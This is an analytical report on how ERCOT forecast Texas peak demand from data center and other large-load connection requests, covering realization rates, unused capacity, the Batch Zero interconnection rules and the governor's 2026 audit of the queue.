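Henry reports in *Large Load Update* that the demand from projects under study rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months before an October 2025 meeting of the PUCT. Eighty of the projects were larger than 1 GW, and those alone would use nearly as much power as all of Texas at its peak. By the end of March 2026 the queue had roughly doubled, to about 410 GW. That growth of some 200 GW is well over the 129 GW added to the forecast for 2031, so the new requests are large enough to explain the whole increase in the forecast without any change in the rules.

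That does not show how much of the increase the rules caused, because a project that failed the 2025 criteria might have passed in 2026 with no change in its plans. Requests also measure developers' interest rather than demand for power. Some developers may have hurried to file before the security requirements took effect, so the effort to screen out weak projects may have temporarily lengthened the queue.

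### The case for counting projects early

The main argument for a broad rule is that transmission lines take longer to build than data centers. Henry found that most projects in the October 2025 queue were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028, just over two and a half years later. In that time a utility would have to plan a line, obtain a certificate, acquire the land and build the line. House Bill 5066 allows the PUCT 180 days for the certificate alone, down from a year. If ERCOT waits for every contract before planning, customers who are ready to operate may have to wait years for power.

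Counting a project in the forecast also does not commit anyone to building a transmission line for it. ERCOT has to study the need and the PUCT has to approve the line, and weak projects can drop out in the meantime. House Bill 5066 weakens this safeguard by requiring the PUCT, when it reviews the line, to consider the same unsigned load, in the amount the same utility has determined. The PUCT's review is therefore an independent check only to the extent that the commission is willing to question the utility's figures.

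The case against the broad rule is that it gives the same weight to projects with very different chances of being built. A half-built campus with a tenant counts for 500 MW, and so does a field on which a developer holds only an option. Counting only projects with signed contracts would reduce this problem but bring back the delays of 2023. It would be better to count early projects at a discount that shrinks as they secure land, money and equipment. ERCOT could then start planning transmission lines early without assuming that every proposed project will be built.

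The argument from construction times is also much stronger for individual lines than for the statewide peak. If a developer might build near Dallas or near Houston, planners may be right to study lines for both sites, because either could be needed. But the data center will use power at only one site, so adding both to the peak overstates demand. Senate Bill 6 left the PUCT free to write different criteria for planning lines and for forecasting the peak. ERCOT's April forecast used one set of projects for both, so a list meant to give planners an early start on lines was also used to estimate how much generation Texas would need.

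## Why requested power exceeds power used

In a request to a utility, a developer states how much power it wants and when it hopes to start using it. Actual demand can turn out lower because the developer never builds the site, requests power for the same project in several places, or opens late and fills the buildings slowly. A finished site may also draw less than its connection allows, or switch off machines when demand on the grid peaks. ERCOT and its consultants have measured most of these effects, with duplicate requests the main exception.

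One formula combines them:

Expected new load = sum over all requests of (requested MW × chance of completion × share used), with each request shifted later by its expected delay

A developer might ask for 100 MW in 2028, 300 MW in 2029 and 500 MW from 2030. If the project has a 50 percent chance of completion, would open a year late and would use half the power requested, its expected load is zero in 2028, 25 MW in 2029, 75 MW in 2030 and 125 MW from 2031. The site would eventually draw either 250 MW or nothing, but expected values become useful when planners add up hundreds of requests.

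In its April forecast, ERCOT appears to have set both factors to 100 percent and the delay to zero. A realization rate combines the two factors and the delay in one number, so it depends on the year. In this example, it is 15 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2031.

### Abandoned projects

In 2025, ERCOT checked the officer-letter projects that were due to open in 2024. According to ERCOT's method report, 55.4 percent of them had energized, meaning they had approval to draw power from the grid. Some of the others may only have been late, so developers may have abandoned far fewer than 45 percent. ERCOT counted projects, not megawatts, so if small projects open more reliably than gigawatt campuses, the energized projects accounted for less than 55 percent of the requested power.

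Most requests in the queue are at an earlier stage than those projects were. In its April newsletter, ERCOT (2026) listed 445.8 GW of requests through 2033. About 321 GW, or 72 percent, was in the category "No Studies Submitted", and only 22 GW had met ERCOT's later interconnection requirements. The first category also includes power that ERCOT studied and did not approve, so not all of its proposals are idle, according to ERCOT's March *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). The update also mentions some cancellations, which reduced the queue slightly, and 137 new requests for about 140 GW that ERCOT was still processing.

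The best independent check is *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, a study by the consulting firm DNV with two of ERCOT's own forecasters. It examined 40 of the 244 data center requests in the utilities' log, looking for signs of progress in sources such as press reports, permits and satellite images, and concluded that these 40 included most of the viable projects in the whole log. Even if all 40 were viable, the log would contain fewer than 80 viable projects, less than a third of the total. The estimate may undercount projects by secretive developers, because many large projects in the log had no identifying information that the team could check.

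When one company drops a project, another may take its place. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a March 2026 report that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their Abilene site, while Meta was in talks to take over capacity from the site's developer, Crusoe.

### Duplicate requests

Duplicate requests lower the average chance that a project will be completed. If five developers compete for the same tenant and only one can win it, their chances average at most 20 percent, even if the tenant is certain to build.

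Nobody seems to have published a count of duplicate requests in Texas. Rosenberg and colleagues tried to avoid duplicates by starting from a commercial database of announced projects instead of the utilities' log, and they believe this removed some of the overestimation in earlier forecasts. Some utilities now ask customers about duplicates. AEP Texas, for example, requires them to disclose overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

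A past energization rate already accounts for duplicate requests, because the sites developers don't choose never energize. Removing the duplicates from a list and then applying the old rate would correct for them twice. But if developers file more duplicates now than they did before 2024, the old rate is too high for today's list.

### Delays and slow starts

Data centers and other large projects with in-service dates from 2022 through 2024 were energized an average of 180 days later than first requested, according to ERCOT. That average presumably excludes projects that had not yet been energized, so the true delay may be longer.

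A delay matters most while the forecast is rising fastest. If every new large load in the April forecast opened six months late, and load grew evenly between the yearly figures, new large loads would be 37 percent below forecast in 2027, 16 percent below in 2029 and 4 percent below in 2032. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their base case had 35.8 GW of data center capacity installed in the ERCOT region in 2027, compared with 19.4 GW in a low case that assumed delays of one to two years and some failed projects. Both cases reached about 44.8 GW by 2030.

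Data centers do not always start computing as soon as they receive grid power. Rosenberg and colleagues used meter data from 54 data centers to measure how many days passed between first using grid power and starting to compute. "Hyperscale" sites belong to the largest cloud and AI companies, and "colocation" sites rent space to several customers.

| Type | Sites | Median days | Mean days | 90th percentile |
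|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 13 | 42 | 141 | 305 |
| Hyperscale, AI | 6 | 0 | 248 | 800 |
| Hyperscale, cloud | 28 | 88 | 289 | 1,042 |
| Colocation | 7 | 0 | 19 | 92 |

The typical site started within three months, but a few took two years or more, which raised the averages. There were only six AI sites, so one or two slow ones could account for that group's entire average. Demand kept rising for another one to two years after computing began. Developers' requests list power year by year and allow for some of this growth, so there is a shortfall only if demand rises more slowly than scheduled.

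### Unused capacity

ERCOT found that data centers that opened from 2022 through 2024 used, at their peak, an average of 49.8 percent of the power they had requested. Butler's *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* reports that in February 2025, energized data centers had a total of 2,805 MW approved and a highest observed use of 1,397 MW. That is also 49.8 percent, so the two figures probably describe much the same sites and should not count as separate confirmation.

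DNV's sample gives a similar result over a longer period. Among sites with at least 4.5 years of data, the highest use to date leveled off at 40 to 50 percent of approved power after two years. Rosenberg and colleagues also averaged the sites' daily peaks, which were only about 20 percent of approved power in the first 1,000 days and rose to 30 percent after five and a half years. ERCOT expects new large loads to have a high load factor, and these sites used power much less steadily than that. However, they are the oldest sites in the sample, and most of them probably opened before companies began building large AI campuses.

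In ERCOT's figures for all types of large load, the share of approved power used depends on which peak is counted. In March 2026, sites with 9,042 MW of approved power had individual monthly peaks that added up to 3,883 MW, or 43 percent, according to ERCOT's status update. (The slide dates the measurement to March 2025, probably by mistake, since the presentation is from 13 March 2026 and the approved total matches the one in ERCOT's April newsletter.) With each site's all-time peak instead, the newsletter's figures give 5.9 GW out of 9.1 GW, or 65 percent. The all-time figure better shows how much the sites can draw, while the monthly one is closer to what the grid had to supply.

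In the March data, the sites' highest combined demand was 3,801 MW, 98 percent of the sum of their individual peaks. Allowing for sites that peak at different times would therefore make very little difference, at least outside the summer.

### Cuts at peak hours

Cryptocurrency mines cut their power use in summer in response to grid conditions. According to Lamb and Morris, ERCOT based the cuts in its 2025 forecast on how the mines behaved in 2024. Lamb and Morris's schedule has the mines back at 80 percent by midnight.

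Rosenberg and colleagues estimated data centers' contribution to the grid's peak by measuring their average load from 4 to 6 p.m. on summer weekdays. For 2025, they estimated that data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, contributed 2.8 GW from 10.2 GW of installed capacity. Mines reduce their use at peak times, but that explains only some of the difference, because sites use much less than their capacity at all hours.

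These cuts will probably matter less as data centers for cloud computing and AI take over. DNV forecasts that cryptocurrency mines' share of the sum of data centers' individual peaks will fall from 51 percent in 2025 to 23 percent in 2035. A mine saves money by stopping when power costs more than the coins it earns, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on AI chips has a much stronger reason to keep them running.

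ERCOT's planners nevertheless assume a lot of flexibility from the mines. *2026 LTSA Update* (Khodabakhsh, 2025) presents a simulation of 2031 in which flexible loads cut their use in 1,901 hours, more than a fifth of the year, compared with 64 hours for 2027. The simulation shows how much planners would need these customers to cut, but it can't show whether they will.

### ERCOT's 2025 reduction

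ERCOT used three of these measurements to reduce the utilities' figures in its April 2025 forecast. It delayed all new large loads by 180 days, then multiplied the load of non-cryptocurrency data centers by 49.8 percent, and finally multiplied any load backed only by an officer letter by 55.4 percent. After the delay, the forecast counts a site that requested 500 MW as follows.

| Project | Calculation | MW counted |
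|---|---|---|
| Data center with a contract | 500 × 0.498 | 249 |
| Data center with an officer letter | 500 × 0.498 × 0.554 | 138 |
| Factory with a contract | 500 | 500 |
| Factory with an officer letter | 500 × 0.554 | 277 |

The next table compares the resulting peaks, from ERCOT's method report, with the unadjusted ones that Lamb and Morris presented.

| Year | Unadjusted (GW) | Adjusted (MW) |
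|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 94 | 85,759 |
| 2026 | 109 | 94,650 |
| 2027 | 138 | 104,295 |
| 2028 | 173 | 121,543 |
| 2029 | 197 | 128,851 |
| 2030 | 208 | 138,944 |
| 2031 | 218 | 144,522 |

The reduction lowered the forecast 2031 peak by about a third. Even after the reduction, data centers' maximum load was projected to rise from 8.2 GW in 2025 to 37.9 GW in 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

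ERCOT gave the years of the projects it used to calculate the factors but not the number of sites, so readers can't tell how much chance affected the averages. The officer-letter factor already counts late projects as failures, and ERCOT also delayed the projects in its forecast, so it probably counted some lateness twice, which would lower the forecast. ERCOT also assumed that every project with a contract would open, which is optimistic and would raise the forecast.

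Within two months, ERCOT also raised its 2031 peak forecast to about 150 GW for transmission planning, S&P Global (2025) reported. At a PUCT meeting on 5 June, Hobbs, ERCOT's vice president for system planning, said that transmission planning required further adjustments. Commissioner Hjaltman had tried and failed to reproduce the numbers from the published percentages. "I don't know what math ERCOT is working with," she said. The commission still let ERCOT use the lower forecast for a year. By December, planners were using 116,554 MW for 2027 and 149,860 MW for 2031, according to Khodabakhsh, so the revision had added over 12 GW to the 2027 forecast but only about 5 GW to the 2031 forecast.

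### The May 2026 measurement

In May 2026, ERCOT proposed a new realization rate as one of two ways to adjust the April forecast. It looked at the computing loads that utilities had reported in 2025 and counted how many of those due by 1 March 2026 had energized. *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) lists the evidence: satellite images, queue records, ERCOT's own load tracking, data on the points where sites connect, and the state estimator, software that calculates power flows across the grid from meter readings. Using several sources makes sense because a site can be approved but not built.

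Neither Woodfin's slides nor ERCOT's public notice of the proposal includes the resulting rate or the number of sites, so the result was much harder to judge than the method.

The measurement's one clear advantage over the 2025 factors is that it covers more recent projects. But it measures only whether a site energized, so a site that draws 5 MW of a planned 500 MW counts as energized. ERCOT planned to apply the rate to the computing loads in the forecast, and Woodfin described no second factor for unused capacity. If completed sites still use only half of what they request, the forecast would include about twice as much data center load as it should.

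The cutoff date creates two further problems. Sites due by March 2026 were at most about a year from opening when utilities reported them, so many already had land, equipment and workers. Projects planned for 2031 have had far less time to secure these, and more of them will probably fail, so the rate is too high for later years. The cutoff also makes the rate too low, because a site that opened on 2 March 2026 would count as a failure even though it would add to demand in 2032. The PUCT chose ERCOT's other method in June, so the adjusted forecast was not based on this rate.

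### What realization rates mean for 2032

The table applies different realization rates to the 256,472 MW that the April forecast added for 2032 and leaves the core forecast unchanged.

| Realization rate | New load (MW) | 2032 peak (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25,647 | 136,965 |
| 25% | 64,118 | 175,436 |
| 50% | 128,236 | 239,554 |
| 100% | 256,472 | 367,790 |

Each percentage point equals almost 2.6 GW, so an error of five points is about as large as the core forecast's growth from 2026 to 2032.

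If finished sites draw half the power they requested, use in 2032 would reach 50 percent of the total requested only if every project on the list had opened by then. It would reach 25 percent if half of the projects had opened, and 10 percent if a fifth had.

Under ERCOT's 2025 factors, the 2032 peak would be about 190 GW if every project had only an officer letter and about 253 GW if every project had a contract, a range near the upper part of the table. These figures ignore the 180-day delay, which would lower them by a few gigawatts, and assume that the officer-letter factor also applies to medium loads. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported in late July that ERCOT expected demand to double by 2032. Doubling the 2023 or 2026 record would mean a peak of 171 to 183 GW and a realization rate of 23 to 28 percent.

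DNV's forecast is far below all of these. In its base case, data centers and mines account for 14.1 GW of the grid's peak in 2035, 11.3 GW more than in 2025. The April forecast has more than 237 GW of new data centers and mines by 2032, so DNV's growth would imply a realization rate below 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues combined slow growth in capacity after 2027 with low use during peak hours. They estimated that growth from national forecasts and a model of where companies build, which they fitted to changes over a single year. They acknowledge that other years might have given very different results. Their figure seems too low to plan around, but it shows how far estimates can differ even when ERCOT's own forecasters worked on both.

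This uncertainty remains even when hundreds of projects are added together, because nearly all of them depend on demand for AI computing, the same lenders and the same scarce equipment. A change in any of these could raise or lower the realization rate for the whole list, whereas independent successes and failures would mostly cancel out.

### The 2026 forecast and the 2026 peak

In July of the forecast's first year, demand peaked at 91,308 MW, near the bottom of ERCOT's seasonal range and 21,063 MW below the long-term forecast.

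New large loads account for 11,443 MW of that gap and the apparent medium loads for 2,841 MW. The remaining 6,779 MW comes from the core forecast, which would have been too high even if none of the new projects had opened.

Weather could explain only about a fifth of the gap. In ERCOT's 2025 model, the spread between weather years is 8 percent, or about 8 GW when applied to the 2026 core forecast. ERCOT's forecast assumes average weather, so an unusually mild summer might have lowered the peak by about half that, or 4 GW.

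The summer was hot, however. Utility Dive quoted the EIA as attributing persistently high demand to "sustained high temperatures", and average demand in each of the six weeks through 29 August exceeded the 2023 record. With normal weather, the peak might well have been lower and the forecast even further off. Weather can also temporarily hide growth in demand. The May 2026 peak was 77,822 MW, slightly below the 78,399 MW of May 2025, although the grid generated 1.6 percent more energy over the month, according to ERCOT (2026).

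The adjusted forecast from 2025 was 2.5 percent too high for 2025 and 3.7 percent too high for 2026. The 2026 figure was 3,342 MW above the actual peak, while the unadjusted version was about 18 GW too high. This is good evidence for reducing the utilities' figures, at least in forecasts a year or two ahead.

The 2026 result is weaker evidence about 2032. New large loads in the forecast for 2026 were less than 5 percent of those in the forecast for 2032. Many of the 2026 sites also had only a few months between the April filing and the July peak, so even a short delay would make them miss it. A site that opened in October 2026 added nothing to that peak but could run for all of 2032. The 2026 result therefore mainly reflects delays, while the 2032 peak will depend mostly on how many projects developers complete and how much of their requested power those projects use.

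### Whether past rates apply to today's projects

ERCOT's 2025 factors date from when few companies requested this much power. It received 519 requests to connect large data centers in two years, compared with 24 in the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas grid operators project confidence despite anticipated record demand* (2026). If the newer buyers have more money and more urgent plans than earlier ones, past rates could be too low.

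Utilities have some evidence for this view. According to Data Center Frontier, AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, 88 percent of them data centers and mines. The utility asks for proof of financial capability, upfront construction money and control of the site, which are much stricter conditions than an officer letter. CenterPoint expected its load to grow by 50 percent by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). In August, ERCOT (2026) estimated that about 205 GW of large load was eligible for Batch Zero based on existing studies. DNV's consultants judged that a large portion of the projects announced in the ERCOT region would very likely be completed, most of them in 2027 and 2028.

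AI campuses may also use more of their connections than older data centers did. Cloud companies filled many older sites gradually, but a company short of computing power has little reason to leave expensive space empty. DNV's sample includes six AI sites, which is too few to settle this. If AI campuses do use more, that could matter more than better financing, because going from half use to full use would double the load from every completed site.

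There is also reason to expect lower rates. Rosenberg and colleagues criticized ERCOT for applying results from 2022 through 2024 to projects that start as late as 2032, since more can go wrong in the additional years. A contract does not remove that risk. AEP noted that the timing of its 41 GW depends on the availability of resources, and a customer with money may still be unable to get enough generation or equipment.

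The April forecast is far too high even under quite favorable assumptions. If projects accounting for 70 percent of the requested power opened by 2032 and used 80 percent of what they requested, the realization rate would be 56 percent and the peak about 255 GW. Projects proposed after April 2026 could raise this, since a data center can go from a new request to operation in less than six years, but they would have to add another 113 GW to the peak by 2032 to reach the forecast.

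## The replacement forecast and the data center audit

In its May request, filed in the PUCT's Project 59772, ERCOT offered the commission two ways to lower the April forecast. It could multiply the utilities' figures by a new realization rate, or replace their large loads with projects from Batch Zero, its one-time joint study of large customers. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and the PUCT chose it on 18 June. ERCOT expected to have the new numbers by mid-August. But on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect, and as of early December ERCOT did not appear to have published an adjusted forecast.

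### A discount or a list

A realization rate shrinks every project by the same share, so a 500 MW request might count as 200 MW. The statewide total might be about right, but no developer is planning that 200 MW site, so the figure is of little use to an engineer designing a line to a particular site. Under the Batch Zero option, ERCOT counts the most advanced projects in full and leaves the others out. ERCOT called this "a firmer starting point for anticipated load", because the same study would produce a transmission plan that utilities could act on.

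ERCOT had to collect documents on hundreds of projects before it could calculate a total, which delayed the planning reports that use the forecast.

The adjusted forecast includes only the projects that can receive all the power they requested without further study, which ERCOT calls base load. The remaining projects in Batch Zero will not learn how much power they can have until April 2027, which is presumably why ERCOT could not use their figures in 2026.

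This method has two weaknesses, which push the forecast in opposite directions. ERCOT counts base load at the full amount in its contract or study, although earlier data centers used only about half of what they requested. It also counts nothing for projects still under study, some of which will almost certainly be running by 2032. The two errors may partly cancel out, but only by luck. ERCOT could have combined its options by applying a measured rate of use to the base load, which would probably have estimated the peak better than either option alone.

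### Arguments over who would qualify

Once the forecast depended on base load, the rules for Batch Zero also determined what it included. ERCOT held more than 80 meetings on the rules and answered more than 290 written comments, according to ERCOT (2026). The PUCT approved them on 18 June, the same day it chose the forecasting method.

Many of the comments were about the date by which a project had to meet the requirements for ERCOT to accept its existing studies without further review. ERCOT proposed 4 March 2026. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) lists requests for 1 June from the data center developer Crusoe and for 10 July from Satoshi Energy and Engie. Cholla asked for a 13-day extension, to 17 March, citing the history of its Project Venus. Schaper Energy Consulting warned against disrupting studies and agreements that developers had already completed.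 The PUCT kept 4 March but gave projects that finished by 10 July a second chance through a separate review.

ERCOT wanted developers to put up security for the grid upgrades they would cause. The Lower Colorado River Authority (LCRA), a public utility in central Texas, also objected. It argued in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) that nobody would fully know the upgrade costs before the batch study, and that dividing them among everyone who benefited would be "impossibly complex". The final rule partly avoids this problem by requiring a flat $50,000 per MW for all studied load and for base load whose upgrade costs nobody has estimated.

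In *PGRR Comments* (2026), filed on 30 April, large energy buyers asked ERCOT to limit the competitively sensitive information it could demand and to drop questions about where a developer would buy its power. ERCOT's August list of required disclosures still includes power procurement. Another company, Mesquite, asked ERCOT to accept a signed purchase and sale agreement as proof that a developer controls its land, and the final rule allows this.

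The commissioners also shaped the criteria before they voted. According to the PUCT staff's *PGRR Comments* (2026), they wanted ERCOT to treat projects that had helped justify new lines in the Permian Basin plan as base load. Under the final rule, such a project qualifies just by being in the 2024 Permian study. It does not have to show a tenant, equipment orders or a construction contract, so the evidence for this part of the base load is weaker than for the other parts.

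### What a project had to show

Base load also includes sites that were already drawing power and sites that had reached ERCOT's final stability check by 1 May. Most unbuilt projects had two routes to base load status and an easier route to being studied. The table compares the main requirements.

| Requirement | Base load, with a customer | Base load, with builders | Studied load |
|---|---|---|---|
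| Earlier studies | Complete and valid | Complete and valid | At least one that qualifies |
| Land | Deed, lease or purchase contract | Deed, lease or purchase contract | Any of these, or an option |
| End user | The developer itself, or a customer under contract | None | None |
| Equipment | All items with lead times of 18 months or more on order | None | None |
| Construction | Order to build the grid connection | Contracts for the whole site and its substation | None |
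| Local approvals | None | All discretionary approvals, such as zoning | None |
| Security for upgrades | Depends on the upgrades | Depends on the upgrades | $50,000 per MW |

Developers had until 10 July to complete their studies, and utilities had until 24 July to send ERCOT the rest of the paperwork.

Before Batch Zero, utilities studied large customers one at a time, and ERCOT reviewed each result. A steady-state study tests whether lines and transformers stay within their limits, and a stability study tests whether the grid recovers after a fault. These studies can become outdated as soon as another large customer signs up nearby, and ERCOT cited the constant restudies as one reason for replacing the one-at-a-time process.

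ERCOT ranks projects that finished their studies between 4 March and 10 July by date, starting with the oldest. A project's studies are valid if they accounted for every project in the area that ERCOT has already accepted. Suppose two data centers near the same substation finished their studies in April and May, and neither study included the other site. The April project can become base load, but the May project has to go through Batch Zero as studied load, even if its developer has a tenant and construction equipment.

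Each developer also had to supply a dynamic model, a computer simulation of how its site would behave in the moments after a disturbance. Large data centers can switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and the sudden loss of 1,000 MW of demand can destabilize the grid. The rules therefore forbid connections where certain single faults would cut off more than that amount. By 20 August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 models and found only about 18 percent acceptable on first review (ERCOT, 2026). Developers had 24 days to correct the rest.

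An option to buy land is enough for studied load but not for base load. On the first route to base load, a developer that will not use the power itself needs a binding contract with a customer that lasts at least five years from the date the site reaches full demand. This requirement is the best protection against double-counting in the process, because only one of the developers competing for a tenant can have that contract.

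The second route does not require a tenant, so it lacks this protection. Two developers seeking the same technology company as a tenant could both qualify if each had its permits and had hired a general contractor and a substation contractor. But a contract for the full construction of a data center is a large commitment, so there are probably few such duplicates.

A 500 MW project entering as studied load had to post $25 million in security, 250 times the minimum study fee under Senate Bill 6. That is still small compared with the cost of the data center, and a company with an investment-grade credit rating can offer a corporate guarantee instead of cash, so the requirement is hardest on small developers. For a base load project, the amount depends on the upgrades it needs. The project can owe its share of a regional transmission plan, the cost of the lines that only it needs, or nothing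 if it needs no upgrades. Most unbuilt base load projects also had to cover the direct cost of their own connection.

The April forecast would have included all 500 MW of the hypothetical project on ranch land. Under Batch Zero, its developer, who planned to provide security only in 2027, misses the deadline, so ERCOT excludes the project and the adjusted forecast includes none of it. If the developer had posted the $25 million in July 2026 and had a qualifying study, ERCOT would study the site, but the adjusted forecast would still exclude it.

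### From classification to a yearly allocation

ERCOT places each project in one of three classes. It includes base load in the study without reconsidering its demand. For an unbuilt site, ERCOT generally uses the lower of the demand in the connection agreement and the demand that earlier studies found the grid could serve. If part of that demand depends on a new line, ERCOT counts that part only from the year the line is due. If the line is missing from the utilities' project list, ERCOT can assume that it will not be ready until 2034, which would keep that part of the demand out of the 2032 forecast.

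Load included in the study competes for the remaining capacity. Excluded load can't connect until ERCOT evaluates it in a later study, and as of June 2026 ERCOT had not proposed the rules for its regular batches.

ERCOT studies 2028, 2030 and 2032 in full, and 2029 and 2031 in less detail. For each year, it works out how many megawatts each site can draw without breaking reliability limits and looks for upgrades that would allow more. Two rules then adjust the allocations. A site's allocation can't fall from one year to the next, so ERCOT lowers the earlier year's allocation if necessary. A site that asked for more than 100 MW gets nothing in a year when its allocation would be below 100 MW. The table shows how this would work for a hypothetical 500 MW site.

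| MW | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid could serve | 80 | 250 | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| Allocation | 0 | 200 | 200 | 350 | 500 |

The 250 MW available in 2029 drops to 200 because the grid could serve only that much in 2030. The 80 MW in 2028 is below the minimum, so it becomes zero.

A developer that wants more power sooner can register its site as a controllable load, which is guaranteed a certain amount of power and may use more when the grid has room. Or it can build its own generators and accept a limit on what it takes from the grid.

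ERCOT must deliver the results of its Batch Zero study by 9 April 2027. Each developer must then sign an interconnection agreement to keep its allocation. ERCOT's first draft allowed about 30 days for this. Oncor asked for 60 because Texas had no standard form of agreement, according to ERCOT (2026). The final rule instead uses the deadline in the PUCT's connection standards, which were unfinished when the commission approved Batch Zero. ERCOT then removes the projects whose developers haven't signed, repeats the study with the rest, drops upgrades that are no longer needed, and submits a transmission plan within 90 days of the signing deadline.

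Batch Zero should reveal the most about real demand at that second step, because developers will know their dates and costs and will have to commit or leave. The adjusted forecast comes too early to reflect those decisions.

### The July screening

Vegas presented the first results to a state Senate committee on 29 July in *ERCOT Update* (2026). The averages in the last column are calculated from his figures.

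| Result | Projects | GW | Average MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 430 |
| Eligible, base or studied undecided | 49 | 25 | 510 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 |
| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 | 430 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 |

The three eligible groups add up to 204 GW, which matches Vegas's total of about 205 GW, allowing for rounding. The 49 undecided projects were waiting for the review of studies finished after 4 March.

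More than half of the requested power had no qualifying study. Those projects, and the ones ERCOT still has to study, are on average about twice as large as the base load projects. One explanation is that the largest campuses are also the newest proposals. Another is that requesting a gigawatt costs little at an early stage, and developers may request less when they have to pay.

The five groups total 498 GW, while the same slides put the connection queue at 474 GW. ERCOT did not explain the difference. The queue figure was for June and the screening used data from 28 July, so new requests could account for some of the difference. The queue was growing quickly. ERCOT put it at just over 438 GW when the PUCT approved Batch Zero. The screening may also include sites that have already connected and left the queue.

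The 65 GW figure was preliminary. ERCOT had checked only whether projects had the right studies and had submitted a model. It had not yet reviewed their land, equipment, contracts and security, and a project that falls short on any of these can drop to studied load. The base load could also grow by up to 25 GW if all the undecided projects passed.

### Where 175 GW may come from

At the same hearing, Vegas told the senators that demand would reach roughly 175,000 MW by 2032, Cobler reported. That is less than half of the April forecast. His slides do not show how ERCOT arrived at the lower figure.

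Adding 65 GW of base load to the April core forecast of 111 GW gives about 176 GW, so Vegas was quite possibly describing an early version of the adjusted forecast. The PUCT had chosen that method six weeks earlier, and the 65 GW was on his slide. But this inference rests only on arithmetic, and a realization rate of 25 percent would give nearly the same total.

The next table shows how the result changes with different assumptions about what ERCOT adds to the core forecast.

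| Added to the core forecast | 2032 peak (GW) |
|---|---|
| 65 GW of base load | 176 |
| The same, less 9.1 GW for sites already approved to draw power | 167 |
| The same, with data centers' past use of 49.8 percent | 144 |
| Base load plus the apparent medium loads in the April forecast | 190 |
| Base load plus all 25 GW undecided | 201 |
| All 204 GW eligible for Batch Zero | 315 |

The second row allows for possible double counting. Under the Batch Zero rules, base load includes large sites that are already operating, and the core forecast includes them too. ERCOT may have removed the overlap, or the 65 GW may not have included those sites. The 9.1 GW approved by April is a rough measure of the possible error. The error could be larger if ERCOT counts growth that those sites have planned but that has not yet been approved.

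ERCOT's treatment of medium loads is less clear. It proposed to use Batch Zero for large loads only, but the April forecast apparently contained 13.5 GW of medium loads. According to ERCOT, an April snapshot listed 157 medium data centers and cryptocurrency mines totaling 8,766 MW. If ERCOT kept all the medium loads and added 65 GW of base load, it would get about 190 GW, well above the 175 GW Vegas gave. Either ERCOT planned to discount the medium loads, the 175 GW did not include them, or that figure came from another calculation.

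The 65 GW is also a total of requests. The forecast will use the lower amounts in contracts and studies, with later dates for sites that are waiting for power lines. ERCOT had also been revising the core forecast over the summer. A final figure close to 175 GW would therefore be partly a coincidence.

### The governor's order

Abbott's letter reached ERCOT five days after the Senate hearing. He directed the PUCT and ERCOT to complete "a comprehensive verification and audit" of the data centers in the connection process before letting them advance. He wrote that the purpose was to keep the grid "stable and reliable", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). He also complained that some data centers had failed to answer a PUCT survey about their water and power use. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center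 Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that only 28 companies had responded, and that the low response had angered some lawmakers.

Besides addressing which projects were real, the order required developers to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. Abbott wrote that projects in violation "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

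ERCOT reacted the same afternoon. Its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) announced that it would not classify projects by 7 August as planned. ERCOT also stopped approving new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to draw power. Through the end of 2026, the pause affected 17 sites that had finished every other step of ERCOT's process. Their combined peak demand was 6,608 MW, but they planned to reach it over five years, so the pause kept much less than that off the grid in 2026. Factories, other large loads, and medium data centers could still connect.

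The industry mostly cooperated in public. A week after the order, Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to the governor's standards. Power companies endorsed ERCOT's batch framework. Operators had little to gain from a public fight with a governor who was threatening to keep them off the grid. Those with solid projects might even benefit from the audit, since each rival that ERCOT disqualifies leaves more transmission capacity for them.

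### Checking every project

ERCOT had always planned some verification. The Batch Zero rules let it demand evidence for anything a developer attested to, and in July it intended to check a sample of projects. After Abbott's order, it decided to check every large project conditionally included in Batch Zero that was not yet drawing power, and to do so before finalizing any classification.

The audit should make the adjusted forecast more reliable. For several of the base load criteria, ERCOT relies on attestations, in which a developer swears that it has ordered its transformers or signed its customer. Attestations are more reliable than the officer letters of 2025 because a project can lose its place over a false statement, but they are still only the developer's word. In the audit, ERCOT can ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules, customer contracts and bank statements, and can inspect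 sites where developers want power before April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies, and ERCOT disqualifies those that fail the audit or don't reply.

The audit can't determine how much power the sites will use. A developer that has a deed, a tenant and transformers on hand passes, even if the finished data center never draws more than half of its contracted demand.

A second, broader survey covers effects on communities and includes medium data centers. Press figures for its size vary. *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (Weber, 2026) reported that ERCOT could collect information from more than 400 large and medium customers, and *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) gave a similar number in September. Inside Climate News reported about 500 developers, with more than 300 in the eligibility check. These numbers are consistent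 with the July screening, in which 326 projects were eligible. Adding the 157 medium sites gives 483, though some of the large projects are not data centers or are already running. In its August plan, ERCOT mentioned disqualification only for the eligibility check. A confidential version of its report would list the medium and large sites that ignored the community survey.

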